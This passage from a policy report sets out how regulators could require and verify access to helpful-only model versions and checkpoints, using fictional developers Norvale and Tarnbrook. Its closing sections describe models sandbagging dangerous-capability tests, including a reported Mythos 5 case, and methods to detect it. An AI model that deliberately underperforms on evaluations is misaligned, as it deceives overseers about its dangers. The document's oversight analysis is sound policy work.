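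These objections concern the depth of access, and neither group discussed helpful-only models. Testers can use a helpful-only model through an API, the form of access both groups prefer. A rule on equal access could therefore cover model versions and testing tools without letting outsiders see everything an engineer can.

The Future of Life Institute asked the European Commission for the opposite change. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) recommended stating that the Commission's powers cover versions from before the developer applied safety measures, as well as the version with guardrails. The Commission kept employee-level access in the final regulation but did not add that statement, which would have settled whether refusal training counts as a constraint that developers must remove.

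Under an equal-access rule, Norvale could avoid sharing a helpful-only model by never making one, or by deleting it after an internal test. A duty to share therefore works best alongside a duty to keep any version used to produce a reported safety result, and a minimum level of access that applies whatever the company's own testers used.

### Keeping checkpoints and building a helpful-only model

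The case for requiring developers to keep checkpoints is that nobody can recover a deleted one. Charnock and colleagues add that outsiders can repeat a test only if they can still use the same model after newer ones replace it. This also makes it harder for a developer to report only its best runs.

The best objection is that the checkpoints could be stolen. Norvale can reduce this risk by encrypting them and storing them on machines with no network connection until someone needs them. It can't do that with a model it is serving to customers.

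Requiring companies to build a helpful-only model would treat them more equally than requiring them to share an existing checkpoint. Whether a company has a suitable checkpoint depends on how it trained its model, and a company without one may have a model that is just as dangerous.

Developers can object that the law would force them to create a hazardous model that nobody wants to use. The new model does add some risk, although anyone who stole the deployed model's weights could make a rough version, for about $5,000 in computing in Norvale's case. Stealing the new model would save a thief that work, and it may be of better quality. The added risk is easier to accept if the model never leaves Norvale's servers and Norvale makes it only when a test result justifies it.

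### Training a model without some of the data

A small data-ablated pair lets a regulator check a developer's claim that it has filtered out dangerous knowledge. The pair would cost Norvale about $700,000, mostly in wages. Results from a small model may not predict what a large one would learn, so the regulator should still test the large model directly. But a filter that failed at small scale would still undermine the developer's main evidence.

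The argument for a full-scale version is that only a large model could show whether withholding documents about tests makes a leading model worse at recognising tests. The objection is that it would cost Norvale more than $500 million. A supporter could reply that a very large company can afford this, but the result would still be hard to interpret. Apollo and AVERI don't ask for a full-scale version.

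### Would a mandate freeze testing methods?

In July 2025, Anthropic warned in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* that rigid government standards would be especially counterproductive because evaluation methods "become outdated within months". Steering provides good evidence for this. It increased misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had little effect on Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two months later. A law that prescribed steering in autumn 2025 would have been out of date before most companies could comply.

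The versions that testers need have changed more slowly. The EU's code mentioned helpful-only models in July 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI were still using them more than a year later. A law can therefore specify which version testers get and let them decide how to test it.

A requirement that names a model version by how it was trained could become outdated. If developers stop training models to refuse and use another method to hide dangerous abilities, a duty to supply a model "without refusal training" would achieve nothing. The law should instead require a version that attempts the tasks the deployed model declines or avoids. The regulator could keep the technical details in guidance and revise them every year.

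Anthropic has changed its position and now treats the speed of AI progress as a reason for more regulation. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside evaluation, on the grounds that transparency alone was not enough at that pace. The company still wants legislators to be able to start with a lighter approach.

A mandate might also come before anyone can carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for presenting a sequence of steps as a list and leaving out steps that severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on. A duty to build could have the same problem. Without an agreed test for a danger, nobody knows how to use the score a helpful-only model produces. Duties to share and retain can start sooner, because a saved version will still be available when the tests improve.

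### How easily voluntary access can end

Britain's loss of early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 shows how quickly a voluntary arrangement can end. But a British law might not have secured that access either, so the case only partly supports a mandate.

Legislators can also weaken a mandate. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement but removed it after months of negotiation with heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois adopted a similar requirement in July 2026 despite strong lobbying by technology companies. A mandate is still harder to end than a voluntary arrangement, because repealing a law takes a public vote and a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement by email.

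A mandate could also lead companies that already give CAISI several versions to cut back to the one the law requires. It is hard to know how many would, but a legislator can limit the damage by stating in the law that the duty is a minimum and that existing agreements continue.

On balance, regulators should mandate access, because voluntary access is unstable and a regulator that has to decide whether a model is dangerous shouldn't need the developer's goodwill to see the evidence. They should word the mandate carefully to avoid freezing testing methods.

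### Which models the duty covers and what triggers it

Lawmakers usually start with the amount of computing used in training. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. The new Illinois law starts at 10^26, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Anthropic suggests 10^25, but only for companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

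Norvale-1 exceeds every computing threshold, at 3.6 × 10^26 operations. But it is Norvale's first model, so a test based on revenue alone would exempt the company until after the release. Anthropic's alternative test, based on spending, would probably cover the company. A smaller company whose model just reaches 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's rules but not under the Illinois law, and probably not under Anthropic's proposal.

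The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger. Anthropic accepts that training a dangerous model may become cheaper and that lawmakers may then need a threshold based on abilities. Regulators could sensibly compromise by using computing power to decide which developers must report refusal rates and keep checkpoints, and test results to decide which must build special model versions.

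The duties to keep, share and build model versions each need their own trigger. A developer must start keeping checkpoints when a training run begins, because it can't go back and save them later. It can be required to share a version once it relies on that version for a safety claim. It should have to build a special version only when a model's refusals leave real doubt about whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. The regulator could use the developer's published threshold at first, but should be able to set a lower one if the developer chose a high one for its own convenience.

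The duty also has to cover updates. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation, so that developers can keep making small improvements. Anthropic proposes requiring a new public report when a model is materially more capable than its predecessors in a dangerous area, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. The same trigger would work here. The developer would make the initial judgement, and the regulator should be able to disagree.

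### Deadlines, waivers and duration

Under the EU's code, 20 business days is enough for most outside evaluations. OpenAI wants a deadline for CAISI too, and would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI misses it. That is fair when the tester is short of staff. But the countdown should start only when the evaluators have a working version, or Norvale could send a faulty one and wait out the deadline. Anthropic's proposal would guard against this by letting the government act if an evaluator had too little time or access.

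Apollo and AVERI's exception is a good basis for a waiver, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company could avoid building a helpful-only model by showing, for example, that a harmless task measures the same skill. The regulator should decide within a fixed time, perhaps ten business days, and publish its reasons so that outsiders can notice if waivers become routine.

How long a company must keep a version should depend on its use. The Illinois law requires developers to keep each unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. That matches the period suggested earlier for released models. A helpful-only model is more dangerous to store than a report, so the same period would be too long, and two years after release should normally be enough.

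The duty to build special model versions should also have a time limit. Anthropic recommends reviewing the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. A legislature could go further and let the duty expire after three years unless legislators vote to renew it. By then, evaluators would know how often testing these models had changed a decision.

### Penalties

Anthropic proposes fines that increase with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue, and a ban on intentionally false or misleading statements. Uuk points out that a single fine may not make a company comply quickly, and asks the Commission to clarify when it can impose penalties that build up over time.

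A daily penalty gives Norvale a reason to deliver a late helpful-only model, but it doesn't help with a deleted checkpoint, which Norvale can't bring back. Deletion needs a fixed fine large enough to outweigh anything the company might gain by hiding evidence.

A regulator could also assume the worst until the company supplies the missing version, counting every refused question as a correct answer. This takes little effort to enforce and gives the company a strong reason to cooperate. The rule would need a legal basis and a right of appeal, since the assumption could be badly wrong.

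Congress may give a regulator more power. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want the government to have the power to block the release of unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, which might include any state requirement to supply model variants. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes another proposal, from the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Either proposal could include a clause on model versions.

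### A sample clause

A clause on helpful-only models could read:

> (1) If a covered model's refusals leave it uncertain whether the model reaches a danger threshold, the developer must give the regulator's evaluators a version that attempts the refused tasks. A developer that has no such version must make one within 30 days of a written request. (2) The evaluators must have working access to that version for at least 20 business days before the model's release. (3) The regulator must waive this duty if the developer either proves that another test would settle the question as reliably or applies the safeguards required of models above the threshold.

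The law would define a result as "uncertain" if the model scores below the threshold but would have reached it if it had correctly answered every question it refused. Evasive answers should count as refusals, or a company could escape the clause by training its model to be vague instead of refusing.

The clause applies to Norvale-1, which answered 32 of the 100 chemistry questions correctly and refused 60. Without refusals it could score as high as 92%, which is above the 50% threshold. If it had refused only 15 questions, it could have reached 47% at most, and the clause would not apply.

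Norvale has no helpful-only model, so it gets 30 days to make one. The evaluators then need about four weeks, so the whole process takes roughly two months. Norvale can avoid a delay by running the chemistry test on a late checkpoint at least two months before the planned release. It can also skip the work by applying the stronger safeguards. The public would then get the protection, but the regulator would not learn how capable the model is.

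Suppose another fictional company, Tarnbrook, plans to publish its model's weights. The model scores 45% on the same test and refuses ten questions, so its true score could be as high as 55%. The clause applies to Tarnbrook too, but the option of strengthening safeguards instead is much more limited. Filters on Tarnbrook's servers do nothing once other people run the model on their own computers, so the only adequate safeguard might be not to publish the weights.

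Tarnbrook could fairly complain that the clause is harder on open developers. The difference is justified, because Norvale can add a filter if a problem emerges after release, while Tarnbrook can't recall its weights. But Tarnbrook has an easier way to comply. Since it plans to publish the weights anyway, it could let evaluators remove the refusals themselves on a secure computer a month before release.

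The clause adds little once the weights are public, because the regulator can then make its own version. BSA raises the problem that a published model may run on thousands of systems its developer doesn't control. The clause avoids this problem because Tarnbrook would have to supply only a version it makes or holds itself.

### Checking where a variant came from

When Norvale hands over a helpful-only model, evaluators have to check that it really came from Norvale-1 and that it is about as capable.

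Fingerprints of the weights help verify the model's origin. Norvale would calculate one whenever it saved a checkpoint on the list and send it to the regulator the same day. A fingerprint recorded only after an investigation began would be much weaker evidence.

A matching fingerprint doesn't show what the file contains. Norvale could save a weakened copy during training and register that. A copy compressed to run more cheaply has a different fingerprint from the original, so Norvale would also have to register the copy its customers use. Evaluators who work through an API see only the model's answers, so someone has to confirm on site, or through secure hardware, that the server has loaded the registered file.

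The person who witnesses the fingerprinting of a model should not depend on the developer for money. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres assess the US government's standards for frontier AI. These centres have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They could also witness the fingerprinting.

Training records would let evaluators check versions made after Norvale registered its checkpoints. For a new helpful-only model, Norvale would record the starting weights, the training examples and the settings. Evaluators could then supervise a repeat of the training and see whether it produces nearly the same model. Small differences are normal, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order. Norvale can repeat this training for about $5,000, but repeating even 1% of pretraining would cost about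 $5 million, so regulators could check only short stretches of pretraining.

Checking records alone would miss anything the company left out, as Volkswagen left its cheating software out of its disclosures. Repeating the run would expose a false account of how Norvale made the helpful-only model, but it would not show whether a method that Norvale described accurately had damaged the model's skills.

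### Checking that a variant is as capable

Comparing the two versions' scores on harmless tasks can reveal that kind of damage if the test is large enough. Suppose Norvale-1 gets 80% on ordinary chemistry questions and the helpful-only version gets 79%. With 100 questions each, the helpful-only version's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points above Norvale-1's to 10 points below it. With 1,000 questions each, the range narrows to between 2 points above and 4 points below.

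The rule should therefore require the whole range to fall within a set limit, such as five points either way. If it required only "no significant difference", Norvale could pass more easily by using fewer questions, since a small test rarely finds a significant difference. Evaluators should also repeat the test, because the same model can give different answers each time.

Even a large test would miss a loss confined to dangerous subjects. Norvale could train knowledge of poisons out of the helpful-only version and leave the rest of its chemistry intact. Evaluators could check for this by briefly fine-tuning the version on the missing subject. The *Deep Ignorance* models had never learned their missing subject and were very slow to pick it up, so a quick recovery would suggest that someone had suppressed the knowledge. A slow recovery would not prove that Norvale had acted honestly, because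 Norvale might have removed the knowledge more thoroughly.

### Choosing and spot-testing versions

The regulator should choose which checkpoints to test from the full set that Norvale kept, just as drug-testing sites choose their own reserve samples. Norvale then can't prepare one good specimen for the test. If it had replaced three of its 15 checkpoints with altered copies, a regulator that picked five at random would have about a 74% chance of choosing at least one altered copy, though it would still have to notice the alteration. Random selection doesn't help if Norvale altered every checkpoint. It also doesn't help with a helpful-only model made to order, because there is only one to choose.

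A regulator can use spot tests to check whether customers get the model that evaluators approved. It can open an ordinary account, send the same harmless questions it used before release, and compare the answers. This would also help it notice an unannounced change. The Model Republic newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* alleges that Google gave users an apparently new model for a week while pointing to an evaluation of the earlier one. Google said it had done additional safety tests.

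The comparison will not be exact. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders often struggle to get the near-identical version and full documentation needed to repeat a test, and that models' answers vary anyway. Filters can also change an answer or send a question to another model. Spot tests would miss very rare behaviour and would not check a helpful-only version, which customers never use.

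### Why a genuine model can still mislead

A model that deliberately underperforms could pass all of these checks. Its fingerprint would match, its training records would be accurate, and it could perform at full ability on harmless chemistry while failing the dangerous questions. A helpful-only model can do this too, as Anthropic's version of Mythos 5 apparently did in two test runs.

Evaluators need other methods to detect sandbagging. Apollo and AVERI want them to have access to a model's internal states by default whenever there is reasonable suspicion of sandbagging, even if the model rarely mentions being tested. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps, or compare its scores across a series of checkpoints. None of these methods is certain to work.

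*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which sets out AVERI's approach, proposes four levels of assurance for audits, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. A regulator could grade evidence about variants similarly. Evaluators would state next to each score how they confirmed the variant's origin, how closely it matched the deployed model, and which sandbagging checks they ran. A low score from a model with a matching fingerprint but no sandbagging checks should count for less than the same score from a model whose internal states evaluators examined.
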